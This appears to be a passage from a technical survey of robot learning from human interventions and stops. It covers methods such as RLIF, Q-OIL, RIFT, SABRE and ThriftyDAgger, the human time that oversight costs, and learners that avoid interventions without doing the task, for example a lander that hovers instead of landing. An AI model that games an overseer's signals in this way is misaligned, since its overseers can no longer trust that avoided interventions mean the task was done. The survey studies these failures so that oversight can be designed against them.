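Other work on robot arms fits the finding about progress. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people tend to take over when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck in the task, and to return control once the robot is through. According to *UniIntervene* (2026), the main problem in training robots with people in the loop seems to be slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure.

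If people intervene because the robot has stalled, the intervention reward becomes harder to learn from. The same move from the same position may bring an intervention when the robot has been stuck there for a while, but not when it has just arrived. A Q-value that depends only on the current situation and action can only average the two cases. *Res-HIL* (2026) therefore spreads the penalty over several steps before each intervention, with the largest share on the last step because the earlier ones are less certain to be at fault. The method also uses a task reward, and it penalises only the first few interventions in each attempt so that the penalties do not outweigh the reward for success.

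### How good are people's corrections?

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how good an action is by how long the rest of the task takes after it. If $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to the goal after action $a$, and $a^*$ is the best action, the score is

$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}.$$

The best action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. The actions in people's demonstrations scored 1.91 on average, and those in their corrections scored 3.16. If the goal is ten steps away after the best action, it is about 19 steps away after an average demonstrated action and about 32 after an average correction. In 30 percent of takeovers, the person left the robot further from the goal than it had been at the start. The person's action was better than the robot's own in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant.

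People correct less well than they demonstrate, even though giving a correction should take less knowledge. One likely reason is that a person demonstrating chooses her own route, while a person correcting has to start from wherever the robot got stuck. People who label a learner's states for DAgger have a similar difficulty.

It may also have been unfair to judge people's corrections against the program's actions. Many objects can be picked up from the left or from the right, and a sensible correction towards the left scores badly if the program has learned to grasp from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections often differed from what the robot finally learned, although both usually led to success, and they suggest that this was because the task could be done in more than one way. There were also few participants, and they worked with simulated robots. Still,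 a learner that copies corrections faithfully will copy their faults if they are poor, or mix two incompatible ways of doing the task if they are simply different.

### Corrections as hints

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It adds a small bonus to the steps the person takes after taking over, instead of penalising the step before the takeover as RLIF does. The learner also receives a reward for completing the task, so it can learn whether following the hint helps.

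The danger of such a bonus is that a learner might get stuck on purpose. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward raises the Q-values of the steps that led to it. The bonus would therefore make the mistakes before a takeover look valuable. Q-OIL prevents this with two sets of Q-values and trains them towards different targets:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),\qquad Q_{\text{hint}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

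Here $r$ is the task reward, and $b$ is the bonus if a person chose the action and zero if the learner did. The learner picks its actions using $Q_{\text{hint}}$, but both formulas use $Q_{\text{task}}$, which doesn't include the bonus, to estimate future reward. The bonus therefore raises the value of the person's action without raising the value of the mistakes before it. On a 20-by-20 grid, a learner with only one set of Q-values overvalued the places it had visited and got stuck, while a learner with two sets reached the goal.

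Q-OIL also trains the learner to imitate the corrections, but only weakly. As people step in less often, the share of bonus steps in the data falls, and the task reward matters more.

Four people then supervised six methods, including a version of Q-OIL without the imitation, on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL learned best, while RLIF failed to learn within the available time. On a real robot arm with a single supervisor, Q-OIL learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30 percent less human effort.

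In two further tests, two-armed robots started from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with a similar method that imitated corrections but gave no bonus.

| Task | Success without the bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Time under human control, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25% and 18% |
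| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 30% | 70% | 24% and 11% |

The coffee figures come from only ten attempts. In simulation, Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections were worst. With perfect corrections, HG-DAgger did about as well as most other methods. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that copying works if the expert is near-optimal.

### Who says what success is?

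Q-OIL took its real-robot set-up from HIL-SERL, an influential method described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HIL-SERL stores people's corrections both with the demonstrations and with the learner's own experience. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from both.

In the test with four people, HIL-SERL also failed to learn within the time allowed, and on the real arm it needed extra training to succeed at all. *GAINS* (2026) found that HIL-SERL's attempts hardly got shorter during training, and attributes this to how little the method learns from the intervention data. But both papers present competing methods, and tests with little human time are weak evidence of what HIL-SERL can do with more.

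Like Q-OIL, HIL-SERL needs a task reward, typically 1 when the task is complete and 0 before. In Q-OIL's pen task, an image classifier detects whether the pen is in the bowl. So somebody must be able to recognise success and train a program to detect it, which RLIF does not require. But the overseer's timing and skill matter less than in RLIF, because her interventions only guide the search for a goal that the reward already defines.

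A task reward also lets a learner ignore bad corrections. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 0.05 for every other step. The paper argues that a learner should copy human corrections where they are reliable and follow its own Q-values elsewhere, which would let it outperform the people who taught it.

### What it means when the overseer does nothing

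*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that also treats an overseer's inaction as feedback. If the overseer leaves an action alone, the learner treats it as good enough, though not necessarily the best. Both interventions and their absence constrain the learner's value function, which must place good-enough actions on one side of a threshold and actions that led to an intervention on the other. In a driving task, a learner that started from scratch learned to avoid collisions after about a minute of expert control. The expert needed to drive so little because the learner also learned from the periods when she did not intervene.

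The hard part is deciding which of the actions she left alone were really good enough, since some of them led to the trouble that made her step in. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, point out that the method of Spencer and colleagues needs a carefully tuned setting to separate them. Their own method, PVP4Real, does not label these actions at all. It trains the Q-values of the person's actions towards +1 and those of the interrupted actions towards −1. Every other action gets its value from what follows it:

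$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Like RLIF, PVP4Real has no task reward. In one experiment, a wheeled delivery robot learned to travel along a corridor using camera images. A person supervised it for about seven minutes, and training took less than 15 minutes in total. Peng and colleagues compared this robot with one trained to imitate a similar amount of human driving.

| Test, 20 trials each | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
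|---|---|---|
| Going straight down an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a person walking nearby | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping when someone suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

PVP4Real assumes, however, that the person's actions are optimal. This is reasonable for steering a slow robot with a joystick but not for the corrections in the Q-OIL study. PVP4Real's formula also lets the value of a good correction raise the value of the step that made it necessary. The interrupted action gets a −1, but the robot has little reason to avoid situations where the person has to step in. Q-OIL solves this problem by using two sets of Q-values.

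How much a learner can conclude from an overseer's silence depends on how quickly she reacts. If she waits until the robot has been losing ground for nine steps, as in the model that best fits the Q-OIL participants, she may let eight bad steps pass before intervening. A learner that takes silence for approval will treat them all as good enough. RLIF also gives them a reward of 0, so the learner can learn that they were bad only if similar steps keep leading to interventions.

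## Does avoiding every intervention amount to doing the task?

If an overseer objects only to disasters, her silence is even weaker evidence that the robot is doing the task. Suppose the lookout on the original delivery grid stops the robot only when it is about to move into a pit. She would not stop a robot that moves back and forth between A1 and A2 forever. RLIF penalises only the steps just before an intervention, so this robot earns the highest possible reward without ever delivering the parcel.

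*Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), later revised as *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyses how much of the learner's behaviour an overseer leaves unspecified when they have only an emergency stop. The stop ends the run without showing the learner what to do instead.

### Behaviour as a point in space

The analysis describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These visitation frequencies count later steps for less, as discounted rewards do:

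$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the circling robot moves down from A1 with a frequency of 0.526 and up from A2 with a frequency of 0.474. A robot on a shortest route makes its last move, up from D2, with a frequency of $0.1\times0.9^6$, or 0.053. It then stays in a "finished" state, which accounts for much of the total frequency.

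A policy's reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action, $\langle d,r\rangle=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. The delivering robot's reward is 0.053, which is its usual value, 0.53, multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

A policy's frequencies are the coordinates of a point. Not every point is possible, because a robot can leave a cell only as often as it starts there or arrives there:

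$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,P(s_0=s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

These equations are linear and no frequency can be negative, so the possible points form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. If a robot tosses a coin at the start of each run to decide whether to deliver or circle, its point lies halfway between the points for delivering and circling.

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the overseer stops action $a$ in state $s$. The expected discounted number of stops is $\langle d,\phi\rangle$, which is also linear in $d$. The points with the fewest stops therefore form a face $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ of the polytope (possibly a flat side, an edge or a single corner). If at least one policy avoids every stop, $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ contains exactly the policies that do. A learner that aims only to avoid stops may end up anywhere on this face.

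### How much the stops leave open

The overseer's stops are informative if all the policies on the face do the task about equally well. The measure is the spread of the true reward $r^*$ across the face:

$$\text{spread}=\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}_{\min}}\langle d,r^*\rangle-\min_{d\in\mathcal{D}_{\min}}\langle d,r^*\rangle .$$

If the spread is at most $\epsilon$, any policy that avoids every stop is within $\epsilon$ of the best such policy. The table shows this calculation for the delivery grid, with results divided by $1-\gamma$ to give ordinary values from A1.

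| What the overseer stops | Best policy that avoids every stop | Worst policy that avoids every stop | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | −180 | 180.53 |
| Only the move right from B1 | 0.53 | −162 | 162.53 |
| All four moves into a pit | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Every move that is not a best move | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

An overseer who stops only one bad move leaves the robot free to fall in from B2 instead. The lookout who stops all four bad moves prevents every fall, but she still allows many different policies. Even counting only policies that always make the same move in the same cell, 21 million of the 67 million never use any of those four moves.

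The strictest overseer leaves three routes, each seven moves long, so it does not matter which one the robot takes. If she also allows only one move wherever two are tied, a single policy remains. But to oversee this way, she has to know everything the navigator knows.

An overseer who is only slightly less strict may leave the task undone. In most of their experiments, Pronovost and colleagues used programs that stop the learner when

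$$Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,a)>B,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $B$ is the loss the overseer tolerates. Suppose $B$ is 0.1 on the grid. If the robot bumps against the wall at A1, its prospects fall from 0.53 to 0.48, so she lets it pass. She lets the next bump pass too, and the robot can stay there forever. To prevent this she has to set $B$ below 0.053, and then she stops every move that is not a best move.

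This may explain why RLIF did so well in Luo and colleagues' tests. Their overseers objected to any action worth less than 97 percent of the overseer's own action, and on the grid every wasted move lowers the value by at least 10 percent.

### Allowed moves that lead to a certain stop

The face also leaves out some moves that the overseer never objects to. Suppose B1 is icy again, so that a robot entering it slides into the pit at C1 whatever it does next. The lookout lets the robot move from A1 to B1, then hits the button at B1. No run that includes the move to B1 can avoid a stop, so no policy on the face uses that move. Avoiding only the actions that the overseer stops is therefore not enough. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, when it is possible to avoid every stop, a policy does so by keeping to actions that appear somewhere on the face.

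This requires less foresight from the overseer. When she was pruning actions, she had to know that the move from A1 was disastrous. Now she only has to recognise the trouble at B1, and the learner can work backwards from there. But the learner has to get into trouble to learn that the move was bad, which is unacceptable if the trouble is a real catastrophe.

The requirement to avoid every stop also rules out small risks, so even an action that leads to a stop once in a thousand tries is off the face. If every route past the pits carried such a risk, no robot that delivers parcels could be on the face, but one that circles between A1 and A2 still could.

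### The lander that stayed in the air

Pronovost and colleagues observed this kind of failure in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. They recorded the flights of an expert program and marked ranges that the expert never entered, such as ranges of vertical speed. Another program then stopped the learner whenever the learner entered one of these ranges.

RLIF learners learned to avoid the stops, but they did so by staying away from the ground. Their behaviour also varied widely between training runs, because many different flights avoid the stops equally well. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, an RLIF learner bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

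A person might have stopped the hovering lander, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when a robot stops making progress. But to notice a lack of progress, the overseer has to know what the robot is supposed to achieve. The lookout doesn't know about the parcel, so a circling robot looks fine to her.

### Staying close to a prior policy

If the face contains more than one point, no rule for choosing among them is right for every task. Whichever policy the rule selects, another policy on the face takes some action more or less often, and a reward that depends only on that action can make the other policy better. The learner therefore needs information about the task from another source.

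Pronovost and colleagues take it from a prior policy, $\pi_0$, which is an imperfect policy that the robot already has. It may come from copying demonstrations, from practice in a simulator or from hand-written rules. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), trains the learner to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

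The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from those of the prior policy, and $\omega$ sets the weight of this term. With $\omega=0$, only the penalty for interventions remains, as in RLIF.

Suppose the delivery robot's prior policy at B1 is to go down 50 percent of the time, right 30 percent, and left and up 10 percent each. The overseer always stops the move to the right. If this choice had no later consequences, the best new policy would be

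$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{-\phi(s,a)/\omega}.$$

With $\omega=0.1$, the robot almost never goes right. The other moves keep their proportions, so it goes down 71 percent of the time and left or up 14 percent each. With $\omega=1$, it stays closer to the prior policy and still goes right 14 percent of the time. With $\omega=0$, nothing in this choice favours going down over bumping against the wall.

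As $\omega$ shrinks towards zero, the best solution approaches whichever policy on the face is closest to the prior policy. For any positive $\omega$, the best solution leads to fewer stops than the prior policy, unless the prior policy already led to as few as possible. Neither result guarantees that the learner does the task better.

The revised analysis bounds the loss in task reward, but the bound includes the logarithm of the number of actions. With four moves, that term is 1.39, while delivering and circling differ by only 0.053 in the same units, so the bound is too loose to be useful for the delivery robot.

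RIFT also depends on how the learner treats a stop. If it treats the stop as the true end of the task, it counts all later reward as lost. Pronovost and colleagues found that learners then put avoiding stops ahead of everything else and forgot how to land, even when the penalty for a stop was zero. In RIFT, the learner therefore estimates the reward the run would have earned if it had continued, so the training target after a stop is $-1+\gamma V(s')$ instead of $-1$.

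### RIFT with unreliable overseers

In one set of Lunar Lander experiments, the prior policy landed successfully about half the time. RIFT did better than RLIF whether the overseer tolerated large or small losses, and its advantage was greatest when she tolerated large ones. The best value of $\omega$ was higher when the stops were less informative, but values within a factor of ten of the best one usually worked about as well.

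Pronovost and colleagues also made the simulated overseer slow or careless. The table gives success rates for some of these tests.

| Overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 66% | 99% |
| Reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacts 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the actions she should stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in 80% of good runs | 47% | 92% |
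| False alarm in 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

The RLIF figures are uncertain by up to about 25 percentage points, so the differences between most of its rows mean little. RIFT's lead over RLIF is clear in every row except the last. False alarms hurt RIFT more than misses do, because they end a run before the learner can observe a landing. An overseer who misses 99 percent of bad actions reduces the average penalty to a hundredth of its size, which has much the same effect as making $\omega$ a hundred times larger.

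When the overseer stopped the lander only in the marked zones, RIFT usually landed it. Some landers crashed when the zones depended on horizontal measurements, which do not show whether a craft is about to hit the ground. The prior policy can make up for situations the overseer misses only if it behaves well in them.

Pronovost and colleagues also looked for cases where RIFT fails. In one, the prior policy had learned only from the same kind of stops. It landed about half the time, like the earlier prior policy, but RIFT gained almost nothing from it because the policy contained no further information about the task. The learner did worse with a prior policy that acted at random than with none. With $\omega=100$, the learner stayed so close to its prior policy that it did not improve.

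### Other ways to supply the goal

A prior policy is one of several ways to give the learner information that the overseer's interventions don't provide, and each way requires people to know different things.

- For a prior policy, someone may have to demonstrate the task, but the result does not need to be near-optimal. A policy that landed half the time was enough for RIFT.
- For a task reward, someone must recognise success and build a way to detect it. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) combines such a reward with a prior policy. A robot starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations and learns small corrections to it from a signal that shows only success or failure.
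- For comparisons, someone must be able to tell which of two runs does more of the task. Preferring a delivery to a run spent circling adds the inequality $\langle d_1,r\rangle\ge\langle d_2,r\rangle$ between their two points, which rules out any reward that favours circling.

The lookout can keep watching for pits in all these cases, because the knowledge of the goal may come from another person or a program.

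### Safety labels with a known reward

This division of labour works well when the goal is easy to measure but danger is not. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A program can measure how much floor the robot has cleaned, but its owner has to teach it to stay away from the stairs, electrical cords and her possessions.

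With SABRE, the overseer does not have to watch the robot while it works. SABRE starts with a large set of candidate rules about which actions are safe, then learns as follows.

1. The robot discards every rule that contradicts the labels it has so far. It takes only actions that all the remaining rules class as safe, or follows a policy already known to be safe, such as standing still.
2. Within these limits, it looks for situations in which the remaining rules disagree about some action.
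3. Between runs, it asks the owner whether the disputed actions would be safe. It must have seen the situation but need not have tried the action.
4. After enough rounds, it uses the policies it knows to be safe to earn as much reward as it can.

A yes-or-no answer is easier to give than a number, but it does not show how close a safe action is to being unsafe. So the robot stays unsure about everything between its safe and unsafe examples until it asks again.

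Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an unsafe action, even during training, and that with high probability it ends up within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy. Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller requires at least about ten times as many runs. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, so reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the labels needed.

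The guarantee requires a policy already known to be safe, a set of candidate rules that includes the true one, and correct labels. If the owner labels even one dangerous action as safe, the robot may discard the true rule and act on the mistake.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulated world with runs of five steps. One path was safe but earned nothing, like circling on the delivery grid. Another earned little but let the robot learn quickly what was safe, so SABRE explored that one first. After 7,000 runs, it had found a near-optimal policy without taking any unsafe actions, and had asked for labels on about 0.2 percent of the situations and actions it met. An ordinary learner eventually did about as well but took many unsafe actions along the way. The labels in this test were always correct, but a real owner's labels would not always be.

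### An overseer who stops too much

An overcautious overseer can make the task impossible. Suppose a lookout stops the robot whenever it is about to enter a cell next to a pit. The only safe way to the goal is through D2, which is next to the pit at C2, so she stops every delivery, and every policy she never stops is worth 0.

The spread across the face is therefore zero, and by that measure her stops are as informative as the navigator's. But the measure compares only the policies she allows, so a small spread is useful only if those policies include good ones. SABRE's guarantee has a similar limit, since a robot whose owner labels half the floor unsafe can at best clean the other half well.

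Pronovost and colleagues give a condition that takes this error into account. To a first approximation, fine-tuning brings a learner closer to an expert if

$$\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\big(d^{\text{learner}}(s,a)-d^{\text{expert}}(s,a)\big)>0,$$

which means that the overseer's stops fall mainly on what the learner does and the expert does not. If an overseer stops the circling robot whenever it moves up from A2, the sum is 0.47. The nervous lookout never stops the circling robot, but she would stop an expert on the route through B1 at five points, including the last move into D1, and the sum is −0.38. Her stops push the robot away from delivering the parcel.

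Caution did less harm on the lander. Pronovost and colleagues deliberately moved the stop zones to cover some or all of the vertical speeds at which the expert flew. RLIF again kept the craft away from the ground. The new zones ruled out the expert's way of landing but left another possible, and RIFT learned to land more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy. Some of its landers circled back for a second attempt when the first failed.

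## How much human time does watching for failures take?

The lookout needs little knowledge, but she has to be watching when the robot is about to fall. The less often it gets into danger, the longer she has to watch for each example. Saunders and colleagues put this into a formula for HIRL, in which a person blocked catastrophic moves in Atari games until a neural network, the Blocker, had enough examples to take over:

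$$H=t\times\rho\times N .$$

$H$ is the time the person spends watching, and $t$ is the time she needs for each observation. The Blocker needs $N$ attempted catastrophes as examples, and the person has to watch $\rho$ observations for each one.

In Pong, the learner at first tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in 166 observations, and 120 attempts were enough to train the Blocker. At 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting them took $0.8\times166\times120=15{,}936$ seconds, or 4.4 hours. After about 200,000 frames, the learner tried to enter the zone only about once in 100,000 observations. The table shows how long it would have taken to collect the 120 examples if attempts had been this rare from the start.

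| Learner | Observations per attempt | Human time per example | Human time for 120 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 166 | 2.2 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Already careful | 100,000 | 22 hours | about 110 days |

The overseer would need 110 days only if she worked around the clock. Working eight hours a day, she would need well over a year to teach the Blocker one very simple rule.

The safer a learner is, the longer a human must watch to collect each example of failure. Better learning algorithms can therefore make oversight take longer, because the learner soon stops making the mistakes that the Blocker has to learn from. A more reliable blocker also needs more examples. The calibration method that Mootz and colleagues describe requires at least 999 unsafe examples to limit missed dangers to 0.1 percent. At 22 hours each, collecting them would take two and a half years of continuous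 watching.

Saunders and colleagues assume that people need at least a tenth of a second per observation. Even at that speed, the second case would take 14 days of non-stop watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms, they estimate at least a year of human time. They suggest starting with a learner that explores aggressively and gets into trouble early, which lowers $\rho$. But the overseer then has to block many more attempts without missing any.

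### Judging imagined failures

People can also judge failures that have not happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) presents ReQueST, a method that makes up behaviour for a person to label before the learner acts. One model generates starting situations and another predicts what would follow from each action, which keeps the behaviour realistic enough for a person to understand. A reward model learns from the person's labels, and the learner then plans its actions to earn the reward that model predicts. In new environments with different starting situations, the learner's final performance was at least twice that of methods adapted from earlier work.

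The program can choose how often the person sees a failure. If half of the imagined clips show one, $\rho$ in the formula is 2, no matter how careful the learner is. Even at ten seconds per clip, the person would see 120 failures in only 40 minutes.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST on the task of collecting objects in a simulated 3D world. Human contractors provided all the data. They first recorded safe behaviour, from which a neural network learned to simulate the world, and then gave feedback to train the reward model. The resulting learner behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning, but this would not meet HIRL's standard of avoiding every catastrophe.

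The contractors had to know how to move around safely as well as how to recognise unsafe behaviour. The simulator, which had learned only from safe behaviour, also had to show what unsafe behaviour looks like, and a simulator can get this badly wrong. In the world model of Seo and colleagues, a car entering the forbidden area jumped to a safe place, so a person watching would have seen nothing to object to.

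### Letting the robot ask for help

HG-DAgger requires a person to watch the whole time, which is impractical when a few people supervise a warehouse full of robots. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot decide when to hand over control. They measure the burden on the supervisor by

$$\text{burden}=\text{handovers}\times(\text{switching time}+\text{human actions per handover}),$$

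with the switching time counted in steps. Suppose switching takes ten steps. Four handovers of five actions each then cost 60 steps, while two handovers of ten actions each cost 40, although the person acts for 20 steps either way. The formula has no term for watching, because the supervisor can do something else until the robot asks.

The robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it is likely to fail. Like HG-DAgger, it measures unfamiliarity by how much several versions of its policy disagree. It estimates the risk of failure by learning a Q-value for reaching the goal. The risk estimate catches familiar situations that leave little room for error, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth.

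The supervisor only has to decide how often she is willing to be asked to take over. If she chooses about 1 percent of steps, the robot sets each threshold at a level that only 1 percent of the situations it has visited exceeded. After she takes over, the robot resumes control only once its risk is well below the threshold, so that it doesn't have to ask again a moment later.

In a user study of ThriftyDAgger, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The method improved the people's performance by 58 percent and the robots' by 80 percent compared with the next best method. Participants also reported less mental load and frustration.

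With this method, the supervisor doesn't have to notice trouble herself, but, as in HG-DAgger, she has to be good at getting the robot out of it. The thresholds also depend on how much time she has, not on how dangerous the task is. If 5 percent of situations are dangerous and her budget covers only 1 percent, the robot must handle many of them alone.

### When are rare questions enough?

For catastrophes, Saunders and colleagues set the stricter condition that a program deciding when to ask must never let a new kind of catastrophe through unseen. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) investigates when a learner can come close to this while asking only occasionally.

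At each step of their model, the learner faces a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action she would take. Let $\mu_t(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in situation $x$ avoids a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities. The learner's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and its own:

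$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy.

Even small risks lower a product, and they build up over a long run as errors do in behaviour cloning. Most learning theory, by contrast, allows mistakes to accumulate as long as their average per step shrinks towards zero. By that standard, 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps may be good progress, but here a single mistake can be fatal.

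The learner never observes these probabilities, since in reality people only see whether a catastrophe happened. It can learn only from the mentor's answers in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalisation, which means that for some constant $K$

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le K\,\|x-x'\| .$$

The mentor's answer for situation $x'$ is nearly as safe in situation $x$ as the right answer for $x$ if the two situations are close together. If $K$ is 0.5 and the distance between them is 0.02, reusing the mentor's answer adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

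This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor for help at an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The small risks from reusing the mentor's earlier answers can add up.

Rare questions are enough if the mentor's policy is also simple enough to learn. Both the regret and the share of steps with a question then approach zero as $T$ grows. The learner must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and one of two conditions must hold:

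- The set has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing the situations.
- The set has a finite VC dimension, and chance plays a large enough part in which situations come up. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible combination of answers.

A mentor who brakes above some fixed speed shows the difference between adversarial and random inputs. An adversary can always pick a speed between the highest at which the learner has seen her drive on and the lowest at which it has seen her brake, so the learner can't tell what she would do. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, even though the rule is simple and the VC dimension is only 1. If speeds vary at random, fewer fall into this gap as the learner sees more examples, so it has less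 reason to ask.

The mentor must be able to show a safe action in any situation the learner asks about. She doesn't have to estimate the risk, judge the learner's plans or choose the best action. But the learner only becomes about as safe as she is. If she would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, the learner's chance will be close to that. Her knowledge is closer to the navigator's than to the lookout's, except that she doesn't need to know where the goal is.

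These results describe what happens as runs become very long, and they don't include an estimate of how many questions a real task would need. Local generalisation also fails if the learner can't detect a relevant difference between two situations. If the delivery robot's sensors don't register the ice on B1, the robot can follow a mentor's answer from a dry day and fall into the pit on an icy day.

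### Automating the decision to step in

A person who trains a robot arm with HIL-SERL has to watch and correct it throughout training. In three methods from 2026, programs do most of the correcting.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, derive the corrections from a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, guides the arm back when it strays more than two centimetres from the demonstrated path. If the arm stays stuck near the object for 20 steps, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the learner succeeds with fewer than ten interventions in an attempt, the system stops intervening.

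Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. On five of them, it needed no more training time than HIL-SERL to reach 50 successes in 50 attempts. Hanging up the spoon took 35 minutes of training instead of 70. People still had to give the demonstration, mark two recovery points on it and label by hand whether attempts succeeded. In this comparison, the objects also started in the same positions every time.

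*UniIntervene* presents a system that steps in when progress stalls. It estimates a value $V_t$ that rises from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion, and computes a risk score from the last $K$ steps:

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the progress the system expects per step, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount that makes older steps count for less. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the arm has been stuck at a value of 0.3 for five steps, the score without the discount is $0.7\times5\times0.02=0.07$. It would be zero if the arm had progressed at the expected rate. This scoring rule is close to the one that best predicted when participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study stepped in.

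When the score is too high, a recovery policy steers the arm towards a more promising situation drawn from a memory of past interventions. On five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, people controlled the arm for 14.6 percent of the steps, compared with 34.3 percent under HIL-SERL. The average success rate rose from 81 to 88 percent.

The successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns during training which of three controllers should act: the learner's own policy, a controller that steers towards a demonstrated path, or a program that plans the steps of the particular task. The system occasionally makes the learner act without help to test how good it has become. The table compares *UniIntervene++* with the other methods on five tasks.

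| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate | What people supply besides demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% | Corrections throughout training |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% | Recovery points |
| *UniIntervene* | 18.8% | 83.7% | Recordings of successes, failures and past interventions |
| *UniIntervene++* | 0.8% | 89.7% | A program for each task |

AutoSERL did worse here than in its own tests because one demonstration doesn't cover every way to fail. In one attempt, the gripper closed without grasping the ring it was supposed to move, and AutoSERL sent the empty gripper along the demonstrated path.

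With UniIntervene++, a person was hardly ever at the controls, but the learner had help for 56 percent of the steps, nearly all of it from programs. On the two tasks where the researchers removed the task program, the success rate fell to zero. Much of the overseer's knowledge had therefore gone into that program, and whoever sets one up has to know how to do the task.

These percentages leave out the time people spend watching. With UniIntervene++, people took over mainly early in training, when the arm could get into unsafe states. Somebody therefore had to be ready to step in, at least during the early part of runs that lasted 29 to 131 minutes. HIRL's formula includes this time spent watching. The experiments are also weak evidence about what automation could do where a single failure is unacceptable, because a failed insertion can usually just be retried.

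### Reviewing finished work

An overseer who can't watch a system at work may be able to check the result afterwards. Software developers have long done this with pull requests, proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually reviews before they become part of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to these reviews at a software company that told its developers to double their output with AI, using data on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

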